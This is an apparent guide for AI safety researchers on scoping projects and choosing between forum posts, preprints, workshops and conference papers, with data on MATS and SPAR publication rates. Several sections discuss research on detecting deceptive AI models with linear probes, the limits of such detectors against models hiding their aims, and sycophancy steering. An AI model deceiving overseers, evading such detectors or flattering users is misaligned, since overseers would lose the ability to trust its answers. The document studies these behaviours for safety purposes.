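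They likewise refused Byrnes's introductory series on brain-like AI, which he discussed on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 151 Steve Byrnes*). He posted it on OSF, another repository. He didn't know why it was refused, but guessed that its unusual format, casual tone, funny pictures, and position between established fields may have contributed.

Researchers with more arXiv experience recommend using a standard conference template and academic citations, and choosing the subject category carefully. A first-time author may also need an endorsement from someone who has already posted there. One rule of thumb is that a post that took under 300 hours probably doesn't belong on arXiv. A SPAR participant working the maximum of about 260 hours would fall short alone, but a team could easily exceed 300. Others have had no trouble submitting, including a mathematician with 28 papers on the site who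 says it usually takes less than 15 minutes.

Joint teams are better placed than independent researchers to post on arXiv, since the professor has probably done it many times and knows what the moderators expect. They also don't have to decide about a conference immediately. The defender of publication in Krueger's thread suggested putting a paper on arXiv, submitting it to a journal for feedback, and deciding after the reviews whether to finish the process. The nonprofit would have something to cite and share within days. The student would still have a chance at an accepted paper, but would need to know before submission who will help answer the reviews.

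## How does the required output change what a project studies and claims?

The deliverable affects scoping from the first week. Scoping means deciding how much of an agreed research question to answer, including which AI models to test, which existing methods to compare the team's own with (the baselines), and how broad a claim the evidence will have to support.

*How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) recommends that a paper make one to three key claims, give evidence for each, and explain why readers should care. A company deciding whether to release a model needs an answer about that model and may not care about others. Someone writing a forum post can stop as soon as they have something worth telling.

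### One question, three write-ups

A detector that flags deceptive answers from an AI model may not work after the developer replaces that model with a successor.

Many of these detectors are linear probes, which read a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and flags any answer whose total is above a chosen threshold. Researchers set the weights using answers from the old model that they have labeled honest or deceptive. The successor's activations will be somewhat different, so the old weights may no longer work.

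The table shows how the team might scope this question for each output. The hours are assumptions that include time for writing up the work but not for building the original detector.

| | Two-week forum post | Internal report for a release decision | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 80 (one person for two weeks) | 160 (two people for two weeks) | 960 (two people for twelve weeks) |
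| Models | One public model and its successor | The company's current model and its replacement | Four model families, with two successors each |
| Compared with | The detector's results on the old model | A detector retrained on the replacement | Retrained detectors, earlier detectors and a classifier that sees only the text |
| Evidence | One dataset | Error rates on the company's own test cases | Several datasets, repeated runs and margins of error |
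| Claim | The detector worked on this pair, and may work on others | The company can keep the detector for this release, or must retrain it first | Detectors of this kind keep working across these families, within stated limits |

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) is a real forum post on a similar question, though it probably took longer than two weeks. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that people can interpret, on models that only predict text. They then applied the autoencoders to the chat versions of those models. This worked well for two pairs of models and failed for the third. The researchers called the post an interim report, put "usually" in its title, and listed its limitations, such as having looked at only one layer of each model. Readers could use the result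 within days of the experiments and knew how far to trust it.

The internal report needs the detector's error rates at a single threshold, because that is how a company runs it. Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUC instead, which is the chance that it scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested lie detectors on a dataset they had not been trained on. On Qwen models, detectors set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. If a product gave 100,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, a detector with those error rates would catch 90 of the deceptive answers and wrongly flag about 30,000 truthful ones.

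The release team also has to allow for small samples. If the detector catches 90 of 100 deceptive test answers, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 83% to 94%. That may be good enough if the company has other safeguards. The report can leave out older detectors and other companies' models because they don't affect the decision.

### What the extra 800 hours buy

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is about as broad as the conference version, but it studies probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos, an independent researcher, trained a probe on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, a chat model and a reasoning model that had learned from a stronger model's outputs. On the first test set, the AUC barely changed, by between -0.011 and +0.027.

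A two-week post could have ended with the finding that the probes still work after a change of model. Tsatsos also trained a classifier that saw only the words of each request, and assembled a second test set of 2,474 prompts. On the first set, which deliberately includes safe requests with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On the second set, the advantage shrank to as little as 0.03 for one of the models. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. The original finding held up, but the probes were partly detecting alarming language. Without the extra tests, an author could easily have claimed that the probes recognize harm.

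A paper on deception would need at least as many comparisons, because many detectors now exist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight earlier probes, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used ten test datasets. *Did you lie?* (2026) compared probes with other approaches, including a second AI that reads the model's written reasoning. Testing eight successors with three detectors on three datasets would take 72 runs instead of one, or 360 if the team repeated each five times.

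Reviewers would also ask what was new. *Rift* (2026) found that deception probes trained on one model family worked on two unrelated families, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.98. Given that result, few reviewers will be surprised that a probe works on a model's direct successor. The team might have to study when transfer fails instead, which is harder and arguably more useful.

More hours won't fix the shortage of reliable examples of strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough cases they can confidently label this way. A model that gives wrong answers after a trigger phrase may only have learned to respond to the phrase that way. A model told to act as a liar may be role-playing, and some prompts seem to change what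 the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere.

All three write-ups therefore have to claim less than their readers would like. If the researchers tested the detector on lies they had instructed the model to tell, they can claim only that it detects instructed lies. A release team that read "detects deception" in a forum post or abstract might wrongly rely on the detector to catch a model that was hiding its aims.

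### Do conferences push teams toward easier problems?

The team could have written twelve two-week posts in the 960 hours it spent on the conference paper. Giving up those posts is a large sacrifice if the team has twelve good questions, but a much smaller one if other people will build on a single answer and need it to be right.

A commenter in Krueger's 2023 LessWrong thread estimated that aiming for conferences could halve useful work for some people and projects. The estimate is the commenter's judgment; nobody tracked what similar researchers produced with and without a conference in mind. A theorist whose work fits no conference could easily lose half their useful work, but a team that was going to run careful experiments anyway would lose far less.

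Some indirect evidence supports the same commenter's other worry, that wanting a paper affects the choice of topic. Newcomers are sometimes told to pick a project with an obvious story, such as a new method that beats the best existing one on a standard measure. This is sensible advice for a first paper, but a team that follows it will avoid questions that have no agreed measure. Nanda also describes a run of papers on small improvements to sparse autoencoders, including some he worked on, as a fad that had taught the field less and less.

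But researchers also choose easy problems when no conference is involved. One academic critic complained that interpretability researchers in the safety community, who are closely connected through the Alignment Forum, had spent too much effort on toy problems. And in the deception example, the team would study instructed lies in all three versions, because it has few trustworthy examples of anything else. (Company researchers may also avoid a question because they expect their employer to block the paper.)

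The sharpest conflict is probably over when to drop a project. Nanda recommends dropping a project by default after a sprint of one or two weeks, unless it looks truly promising. A team that has promised a student a paper can't easily drop the project in week eight. At least one experienced supervisor tries to limit the damage from needing a paper by having students do the best science they can for most of the project and only then package it for a conference. They undo any packaging that made the work worse before posting the preprint. This keeps the conference's demands from shaping the choice of question, but the team still has to plan expensive baselines early.

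### Does research without reviewers become vague or repetitive?

Academics make the opposite complaint about open-ended work. One commenter on Krueger's post had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some replied that the ideas were too loosely connected to code or mathematics for them to judge, or even to call wrong. A claim like "detectors mostly carry over between models" can't be judged either until the author specifies the models, the test and the size of the drop in performance that would count as failure. Conference reviewers will usually ask for these details, but forum readers may not.

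The complaint about rediscovered methods also has some support within AI safety. Nanda lists repeating existing work as a common mistake in interpretability, and thinks researchers have "way less of an excuse" now that AI models can search the literature for them. But researchers sometimes know the work they fail to cite. A reader of a forum post on causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of a model's inner workings, pointed out closely related academic work. One of the researchers replied that they knew that work well and considered theirs importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it and hoped to correct this in the preprint. So writing a more formal version gave them a reason to explain the difference, even without a referee.

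Other forum readers defended some reinvention because a second group often sees a problem differently. That reason hardly justifies rebuilding a detector that someone has already released.

Formal papers can also be vague. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* points out that developers have presented some probes as deception detectors although the training data effectively made them lie detectors. Tsatsos, working alone, added a text-only baseline and a second test set. A team can hold itself to a reviewer's standards without submitting anything, but it is easier to skip a check that takes a lot of work when nobody will ask for it.

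### ICML's rule against thin slices

If the conference version is too big, a team may be tempted to split it. One student could lead a paper on chat models and another could lead one on reasoning models, with the professor and the nonprofit mentor as authors on both.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, announced a stricter policy on "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. ICML 2026 treated all of an author's submissions as prior work for one another. Authors had to cite and discuss their related submissions in each paper's main text and attach anonymized copies. ICML could also reject a paper if it was too small an advance over a related submission.

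Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, failing to cite and discuss a related submission counts as abuse of peer review. The organizers may desk-reject that paper or everything its authors submitted. Agarwal and colleagues warned that senior researchers could have all their papers rejected even if they didn't know about the violation.

The rule matters for mentors who supervise several participants. If two participants study similar probes and the mentor is an author on both papers, each paper counts as prior work for the other, even if the participants have never spoken. Two people who could each have led a 480-hour paper may have to share one 960-hour paper. Combining the work is better for reviewers and probably for readers, but makes it harder for a short program to give every participant a paper.

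NeurIPS has a similar rule, which also covers papers that overlapping authors have submitted to other archival venues. It is more lenient about other people's recent work. In 2026 it generally treated work that appeared online after March 1 as contemporaneous, so reviewers could not reject a paper for adding too little to that work. Authors still had to cite it and compare results where feasible. If NeurIPS keeps a similar cutoff for 2027, the team will have to treat both *Rift* and Tsatsos's study as prior work.

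### Unfinished ideas and negative results at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has made some room for papers that don't report a successful new method. NeurIPS (2026) asked authors in its main track to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret the criteria according to the type, which nobody can change after submission.

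At NeurIPS, Concept & Feasibility is for a highly novel idea that is too large to validate in one paper. The conference's example is capsule networks, a new type of neural network that its inventors had tested only on a range of simple image tasks. The reviewing guidelines still require strong support for the idea, so the category may suit open-ended safety research less well than it first appears. The guidelines contrast these papers with workshop submissions, whose ideas may be only partly supported or still in progress.

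Negative Results has an equally high bar. If the deception detector failed on every successor, the team would have to explain why through careful experiments or proofs, and show that the failure matters and contradicts something many researchers believe. The positive results in *Rift* would help make the failure surprising. But the team couldn't simply blame a change in the activations, because Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors with almost no loss of accuracy. The team wouldn't have to offer a remedy, but explaining the failure could still take longer than showing that a detector worked.

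Most teams will probably be better off choosing General. Its guidelines count new insight from evaluating existing methods as original, so a careful comparison of existing detectors can qualify as original work. NeurIPS also has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, which suits papers whose main contribution is a new test.

### Results that fit neither output

A failed replication is hard to publish. Suppose a student tries to reproduce the transfer between model families in *Rift* and gets an AUC of 0.6. The original result may be fragile, or the student's code may have a bug. To find out, the student would first have to repeat the original experiment exactly, which could take weeks. Reviewers might then decide the replication isn't novel enough. The student therefore has little reason to continue, and the next team may repeat the same failed attempt.

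NeurIPS doesn't require experiments in a theory paper, but the proofs have to be sound, so one missing step can hold back the whole paper. A forum post can present the gap as an open question, and a workshop may accept the partial result. If the program ends before anyone writes up the work, the notes may sit unread in a shared folder.

Researchers often report smaller failures as part of a larger write-up. Kissane and colleagues reported the model pair on which their method failed, and traced the failure to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. Tsatsos included an appendix on a preliminary test with models trained by reinforcement learning. Those models had changed too little from their base models to show whether a probe would still work after a model changes. Nanda thinks well of researchers who release careful negative results, and considers such results much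 better than poorly supported positive ones.

After NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors can choose within two weeks to publish it under their names on the reviewing site. The site marks the paper as rejected, so it won't help a student's publication record, but other researchers can see what the team tried.

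## How do mentorship-program projects become conference papers, and how often?

A mentorship project usually ends with a poster, a talk or a report. When MATS closed its winter 2026 round on March 28, all 87 participants presented posters and several teams gave talks. Turning a poster into a conference paper takes months more work, much of it after the main program's stipend has ended. The figures are incomplete, but perhaps a third of MATS participants get a paper into a top conference, and the share is probably higher among those who receive an extension.

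### From the poster to the reviews

Mentorship programs grade work differently from conferences. In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni marked each participant's research plan out of 100. They gave up to 20 points for explaining how AI might cause harm, 40 for how the project would reduce that risk, and 40 for the planned work and outputs, so a plan could score well even if the participant had run no baselines. The median plan scored 76.

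The team therefore starts with the missing experiments. It runs existing methods on the same data, repeats its own runs and perhaps adds a model or two. Participants in the 2024 MATS extension often described the main program as a "melting pot of ideas", where they learned about the field and started projects. They valued the extension because it let them finish experiments and write up the results. Many said the extension was often the only place where they produced legible work.

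The team also has to find out what others have already done, preferably before running experiments. In 2024, some new MATS participants were extending a former participant's research, but nobody introduced them at the start. MATS thought an early introduction could have saved several weeks.

Then the team rewrites the draft for readers who don't know the mentor's research agenda. The mentor can't do much of this because their time is limited. In winter 2023–24 the median participant reported two hours of contact a week, and mentors usually give less time during an extension. Research managers also help with papers, but 40% of the mentors who worked with one suggested that their manager could have more research experience. A manager with little research experience can keep a draft on schedule but may not notice that its main claim is weak.

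Releasing code is easy if the team has kept good records. Extension participants wanted more help with storing experimental results and managing software environments across a team. A team that has done neither may have to rerun experiments before it can publish code that reproduces its figures.

The team then submits, sometimes to a workshop first. (It should check early whether the conference restricts teams that have no published author.)

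Conference reviews may arrive after participants have left the program. NeurIPS took eleven weeks to send out reviews in 2026. At that pace, its 2024 reviews would have arrived on August 7, almost two weeks after the MATS extension ended. MATS followed up with 18 participants about five months after the program. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs and three had no job. A former participant in any of these situations might still have to run new experiments for a reviewer within days.

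### Who pays for each step?

MATS used to rely on outside donors to fund participants during its extension, and in 2024 they generally needed a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy to take part. Of the 42 who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, 30 received grants, and five others already had them. That fund is now closing. The current extension comes with funding and accepts over 80% of applicants, according to the MATS page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

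SPAR participants were unpaid in 2025, but SPAR projects can apply for grants of up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing and access to models.

The table shows who usually pays under these terms. The later rows are approximate, because teams make their own arrangements once a program ends.

| Step | MATS participant with an extension | SPAR participant |
|---|---|---|
| Result at the end of the program | MATS pays a stipend and for computing | Unpaid; a SPAR grant may cover computing |
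| Missing experiments and baselines | Extension funding; the mentor's employer may add computing | Unpaid; computing from the rest of the grant or the mentor's institution |
| Related work, rewriting and code release | Extension funding | Unpaid; little computing needed |
| Submission | Extension funding, if it lasts until the deadline | Unpaid |
| Author response | Extension funding, a new employer, or nobody | Unpaid; someone has to find computing for new experiments |

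An academic partner can be very useful in the case shown in the table's last row. A PhD student who worked on the project is probably still on a university stipend when the reviews arrive, and may be able to use the lab's computers.

### Contrastive activation addition, from forum post to award

Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, took part in MATS's eight-week program in summer 2023, with Evan Hubinger as her mentor. She studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear.

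She built a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behavior in one direction. Her forum post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, describes making the vector from a set of sycophancy examples published by Anthropic. The vector could also raise or lower the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. She thought the method could be a promising way to study dishonesty.

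Rimsky's follow-up post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, tested the idea on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model trained to act as an assistant. Adding the vector made the model more eager to please and less accurate. Rimsky released the code with the post, so other researchers could check the work long before the conference paper appeared. She also thanked Alex Turner, another safety researcher, for feedback and ideas.

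Readers soon asked for a comparison with a baseline. One argued in the comments on *Modulating sycophancy* that ordinary training, or a simple variant of it, would probably need about as few examples and carry over to new questions about as well. A conference referee could easily have raised the same objection. Neither post's main result resolved it, because each showed only that a vector changes a model's behavior, not that it works better than training.

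The team had an answer by January 2, 2024, when Rimsky published *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* on the Alignment Forum. The team had compared the vectors with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and few-shot prompting (putting example answers in the prompt). The vectors carried over to new questions better than either method for increasing sycophancy, and at least as well for reducing it.

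Alex Turner, by then a collaborator, wrote up the same results and described further changes. The experiments now included a larger model, Llama-2-13b-chat. The researchers had also tested whether steering damaged the model's general abilities, and found only a slight drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Steering could be combined with fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, and the gains from each added together.

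The comparison with prompting was still incomplete. A commenter suggested trying the obvious prompt of asking the model not to be sycophantic. One of the researchers added that they should have varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They had used it to tell the model to be "honest" in every experiment, which may have distorted the results.

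The resulting paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on natural language processing. In the several months between the summer program and the January results, the project had gained a more experienced collaborator, a larger model, two baselines and a check for side effects. Most of these additions addressed questions a skeptical reader would ask.

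MATS features this paper on its website, and few projects turn out so well, so the case is better evidence of what a paper requires than of what a new participant should expect.

### How many people in the 2024 extension reached a conference?

MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied for its April to July 2024 extension. Most respondents to its survey near the end of the extension worked in London. MATS published the findings on February 12, 2025, according to LessWrong's *MATS Program* page.

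The retrospective's figures for conference papers are inconsistent. According to its summary, 75% of participants published in some form, which could be a paper, a forum post or code, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference". Taken literally, this means 57% of 75%, or about 43% of participants. But according to the body, about 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. If the percentages apply to all 36 people, the summary implies that 15 or 16 had a conference paper, while the body implies that 20 or 21 had a peer-reviewed one.

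The other figures don't show which is right. The percentages for jobs and PhDs all match whole numbers of people out of 18, so they probably come from the follow-up. But 75% of 18 is 13.5, so MATS either rounded or counted publications another way. "Peer-reviewed" could also include workshop papers, and an ICML workshop was one of the main deadlines that spring. The safest reading is that roughly half of this group got a paper through some form of peer review.

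About a third of participants produced less than they had initially aimed for, about a third met their goals, and about a third exceeded them. They had reason to hope for more than their peers because they had passed a selection process and received four more months of funding.

### The mentors' forecast

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors what their participants could likely achieve in the next year if they wanted to. Mentors assessed 56 of the 63 participants and thought 43 of those 56 (77%) could publish a first-author paper at a top conference.

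Even the extension's higher figure of 57% is 20 percentage points below the forecast. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Some participants who could have written a paper may have preferred to do something else. On the other hand, the extension's figure covers only people who had done well enough to continue, and some of their papers may have been at workshops or had another first author. On balance, the forecast looks too optimistic.

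Mentors also overestimated what they would gain from the program. Many fewer found that it had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks. A professor new to short mentorship programs could easily make the same mistake.

At the end of that program, over 60% of participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. But the number had fallen since the start, whereas it had risen during the previous summer's program. MATS suspected this was because people had stuck to a publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction.

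### Counts for later rounds

Newer figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of unsigned analyses dated May 10. The analyses are not on MATS's website and their origin is unconfirmed, but their headcounts roughly match MATS's announcements. They cover 87 people from winter 2026, the number MATS reported, and 96 from summer 2025, when MATS had 98.

The table uses counts from *Do application features predict post-program publications?* to show how many participants had at least one tracked publication, which could be a preprint that no conference had accepted. People who attended several rounds are counted only in their latest one.

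| Round | Main program only | With an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | None yet |

The 76% for the extension after winter 2023–24 is close to the 75% MATS reported for publication in any form. The whole round also did worse than its mentors had forecast. More than two years later, only 33 of the 51 people in the table (65%) had published anything the tracker counted, as first author or otherwise.

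The winter 2026 cohort looks bad only because the program had ended six weeks before the analysis. Some summer 2025 participants were probably still on their extensions.

Over the four earlier rounds, 75% of participants with an extension had a publication, compared with 59% of those without one. The extra months surely help, but mentors also endorse the people they expect to do well for extensions. People who already publish also tend to keep publishing. In the two latest rounds, the score for an applicant's publication record was the strongest single predictor of whether they published after joining.

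MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, 106 of which the analysis could match to a program round. Of those 106 alumni, 68 reported having published something since the program, and 35 (33%) reported having a paper at a top conference. Excluding the summer 2025 participants, who had only just finished, 29 of 73 (40%) reported a top-conference paper.

Seven of the ten respondents from the winter 2023–24 round had a top-conference paper. This is close to the mentors' forecast of 77%, but ten self-selected respondents are too few to show that the forecast was accurate. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, which would raise the reported rates. Blank answers were counted as "no", which lowers the rates, though probably by less. For a typical participant, 40% therefore looks optimistic.

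An older survey found a similar rate for publication in general. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs. Of the 72 who responded (46% of the total), 68% had published alignment research, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

### Numbers used in recruiting

MATS's public totals don't show how likely a project is to become a conference paper. MATS counts 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 research papers, or about one paper for every three people. The share of participants who published may not be a third, because several people may share a paper and one person may write several. Participants who joined in 2026 have also had little time to publish.

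The totals also vary with the source. A June 3 MATS notice on the mailing list DMANET (2026) gave over 200 papers and 12,300 citations, while the MATS website now gives over 19,000 citations. Neither source gives the number of papers accepted at conferences. MATS's public list of participants' research also mixes papers with essays, such as one from November 2026 on how to distribute wealth once human labor is no longer needed.

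MATS is more specific about one large group of mentors, which includes researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research. It tells applicants that people who work with this group often get funding and mentorship to complete their projects after the program, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". That may well be true, but the statement includes no count of papers or mention of conference acceptance.

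SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints with participants as coauthors, so a project counts even if the team only posts a preprint. In a round the size of spring 2026, which had more than 130 projects, "most" would mean at least 66 papers or preprints. SPAR doesn't say how many papers from its projects ICML and NeurIPS have accepted, or whether they were in the main program or at workshops.

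SPAR's claim is plausible for preprints, since many teams keep working together after the three-month program. It is much less plausible for papers at the main conferences, because participants are part-time and many have never done research before. A student who needs an accepted paper should ask their mentor how many earlier projects led to one and who responded to the reviewers.

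## What does a non-archival workshop offer a short project?

A team that can't finish a conference paper in three months can often finish a workshop paper. Several safety workshops in 2025 and 2026 took four-page papers, and one took two-page papers. Decisions came within three to five weeks. Non-archival workshops don't formally publish papers, so the team can later expand the work and submit it to a full conference.

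### From the call for papers to the poster

Researchers who want to run a workshop have to propose it to the conference. ICLR (2026) received 135 valid proposals and had rooms for 40. ICLR gives no preference to workshops that have run before, so a team can't count on last year's workshop coming back.

Workshop organizers publish a call for papers with the topics, page limit and deadline. Authors usually submit an anonymized paper through OpenReview, the website the main conferences also use, and volunteers review it. Some workshops don't let authors respond to reviews. The organizers of Actionable Interpretability, a workshop at ICML 2025, told authors there would be no rebuttal phase. This suits participants whose program has ended, since they don't have to run new experiments at short notice, but it also means they can't correct a reviewer who has misread the paper.

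Most accepted authors present a poster at a one-day meeting, and a few give a talk. A non-archival workshop has no proceedings (a conference's official collection of papers), but the paper may still become public. ICLR requires workshop organizers to put every accepted paper on OpenReview by the decision date, so a team that needs company clearance should get it before submitting.

ICLR also encourages workshops to accept "tiny or short" papers, partly to attract authors who don't usually publish at machine learning conferences. Suitable papers include a test of a simple idea, a modest theoretical result, or a follow-up experiment on someone else's paper. A student who fails to reproduce a published result could report the attempt this way. Authors may use AI, but people have to do most of the writing and thinking.

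### Why the lack of proceedings matters

NeurIPS can desk-reject a paper at any point for breaking its rule against dual submission, but it explicitly allows authors to submit the same work to non-archival workshops. It also tells reviewers who recognize a paper from a workshop not to mention this in their reviews, to protect the authors' anonymity.

ICLR's 2027 rules have much the same effect. They make an exception for work presented at workshops, which ICLR defines as venues without publication proceedings. The exception would not cover a workshop that publishes proceedings, so authors need to check the workshop's call for papers before they submit.

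Suppose a team submitted a paper to NeurIPS on May 6, 2026. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML took papers until May 8, and its organizers said they welcomed work under review at NeurIPS. The team could have sent the workshop the same paper two days later and presented it in Seoul in July while waiting for the NeurIPS decision. A team that wasn't ready for NeurIPS could have sent the workshop an early version and submitted the full paper to ICLR in September.

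It is usually better to submit to a workshop before a conference. ICLR doesn't want its workshops to be mainly a venue for work already presented at machine learning conferences. Other workshops are more relaxed about this, but the authors may get little feedback. For papers already accepted at ICML, the Actionable Interpretability workshop checked only relevance.

### Four safety workshops

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has grown quickly. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the NeurIPS 2025 edition attracted more than 600 people. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), who chaired the program, counted 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026 in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. In 2026 they had room for roughly 200 in-person posters, or one for every four submissions, which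 made a poster spot about as hard to get as a place in the main NeurIPS program. They accepted other papers that met their standard as virtual posters, so the overall acceptance rate was probably higher.

The workshop on technical AI governance covers tools for overseeing AI, such as evaluations, safeguards and access controls. *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025) lists the talks and posters from its first edition, at ICML 2025. Soder and Wei proposed a second edition for 2026 because the field had no consistent venue of its own (*Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*).

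The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety nonprofit, had six papers at that second edition, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). One, which won a best paper award, shows how an inspector could check what a data center had been running by exactly reproducing an AI model's outputs. Another analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI if they wait too long. That kind of policy analysis would be hard to fit into the main ICML track, which asks for reproducible experiments or sound theory.

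The other two workshops covered broader subjects. The Trustworthy AI for Good workshop at ICML 2026 accepted papers of two to eight pages and had a special theme on cooperative AI. The Regulatable ML workshop at NeurIPS 2025 took papers on law and regulation, including who should be liable for harm caused by AI agents. Both were non-archival and used double-blind review.

The table gives the dates of three of these workshops. The interpretability workshop's page limits come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), and its dates come from *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026). The last row shows the timetable ICLR has set for all its 2027 workshops.

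| Workshop | Length | Papers due | Decisions | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatable ML, NeurIPS 2025 | 4 or 9 pages | Aug 29, 2025 | Sept 22, 2025 | 24 days |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2026 | 4 or 9 pages in the 2025 edition | May 8, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | 35 days |
| Trustworthy AI for Good, ICML 2026 | 2 to 8 pages | May 9, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 23 days |
| All ICLR 2027 workshops | Varies | Feb 1, 2027 (suggested) | By Feb 26, 2027 | 25 days |

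A team should go by the dates in the workshop's own call, because the conference's general timetable can be misleading. For 2026, ICML suggested a submission date of April 24 and gave a decision deadline of May 15, but both ICML workshops in the table took submissions in May and listed decision dates in June.

The May deadlines fell about a week before the end of SPAR's spring 2026 round. A participant working five hours a week would have worked just under 60 hours by then. That is too little for nine pages with proper baselines but may be enough for a short paper on one result. MATS participants who finished on December 4, 2026, have eight weeks before the suggested submission date for ICLR's workshops. They would have a decision by February 26, more than two months before ICML announces its decisions.

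### What is a workshop paper worth to each partner?

The participant probably gains the most. The deadline gives a loosely planned project a date to work toward, as one did for the MATS extension in May 2024. Acceptance also shows employers that people outside the program read the work and thought it worth presenting. MATS lists a project accepted at NeurIPS workshops among the notable outputs of its summer 2024 round.

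The contacts a nonprofit makes at a workshop may matter more to it than having its paper accepted. According to ICML, the poster session at the 2025 governance workshop overlapped with office hours held by the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the US government's center for AI standards (CAISI). A nonprofit that wants regulators to adopt a method for inspecting data centers would struggle to find a better audience at the main conference, where its poster would be one of thousands.

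The professor gets little credit for a workshop paper. The Munich Center for Machine Learning counted its workshop papers separately from those in the main NeurIPS program, and a tenure committee is likely to make the same distinction. A PhD student can use a workshop paper to show an advisor that the project is making progress, but will usually still need a full paper for the thesis.

Both academics can benefit from the comments if they arrive early enough. Regulatable ML sent its decisions on September 22, 2025, two days before the ICLR deadline, which left time to fix a confusing paragraph but not to add a baseline. The 2026 interpretability workshop was due to send its decisions on June 12, fifteen weeks before the next ICLR deadline, which is long enough for several new experiments. Authors could also talk to people at their posters in July and still have eleven weeks left.

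### Thin reviews and expensive trips

Workshop reviewers are volunteers with many short papers to read, and some now appear to leave the work to AI. Arditi and colleagues ran every review through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. In 2024 almost every review appeared to be human-written. In 2026 Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews, and the full text of 17%. If the fully flagged reviews were spread at random, a paper with three reviews would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one.

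Pangram detects a style of writing, so some of these reviewers may have formed their own opinion and had an AI model write it up. But the chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received both a human-written review and an AI-generated one, and the scores in the AI-generated reviews were 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, but it suggests that a flattering workshop review may be a poor guide to how a careful conference reviewer would respond.

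The same analysis gives teams on short projects a reason not to have an AI model draft their paper in the last days before a deadline. Papers that read as heavily AI-generated had a much lower acceptance rate, and more than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had few flagged passages. This doesn't prove that the style caused the rejections, since people who have a model do the writing may also have done weaker research. The chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references.

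Travel can cost more than the project did. A flight to Seoul for one poster session is expensive for an unpaid SPAR participant. Trustworthy AI for Good offered travel funding to authors of accepted papers on its cooperative AI theme and to under-represented groups. ICLR also offers financial assistance to workshop authors, but they need their decisions in time to apply. Authors who can't travel may be able to present a virtual poster or a recorded video, but they will probably meet fewer people.

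### Does the team go on to a conference?

A workshop acceptance can also make it easier to stop before finishing the full paper, which only the academics still need. The participant has something for a CV, the mentor has shown the result to the intended audience, and the remaining baselines would take months.

Stopping at a workshop paper can be the right choice for the nonprofit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which MIRI presented at the first governance workshop, calls its ideas "relatively nascent" and is meant as a starting point. The next year's workshop included several MIRI papers on how to verify that countries were obeying limits on AI. A nonprofit can develop an idea through a series of short papers like this, but a student who did the same might reach the end of a PhD without a conference publication.

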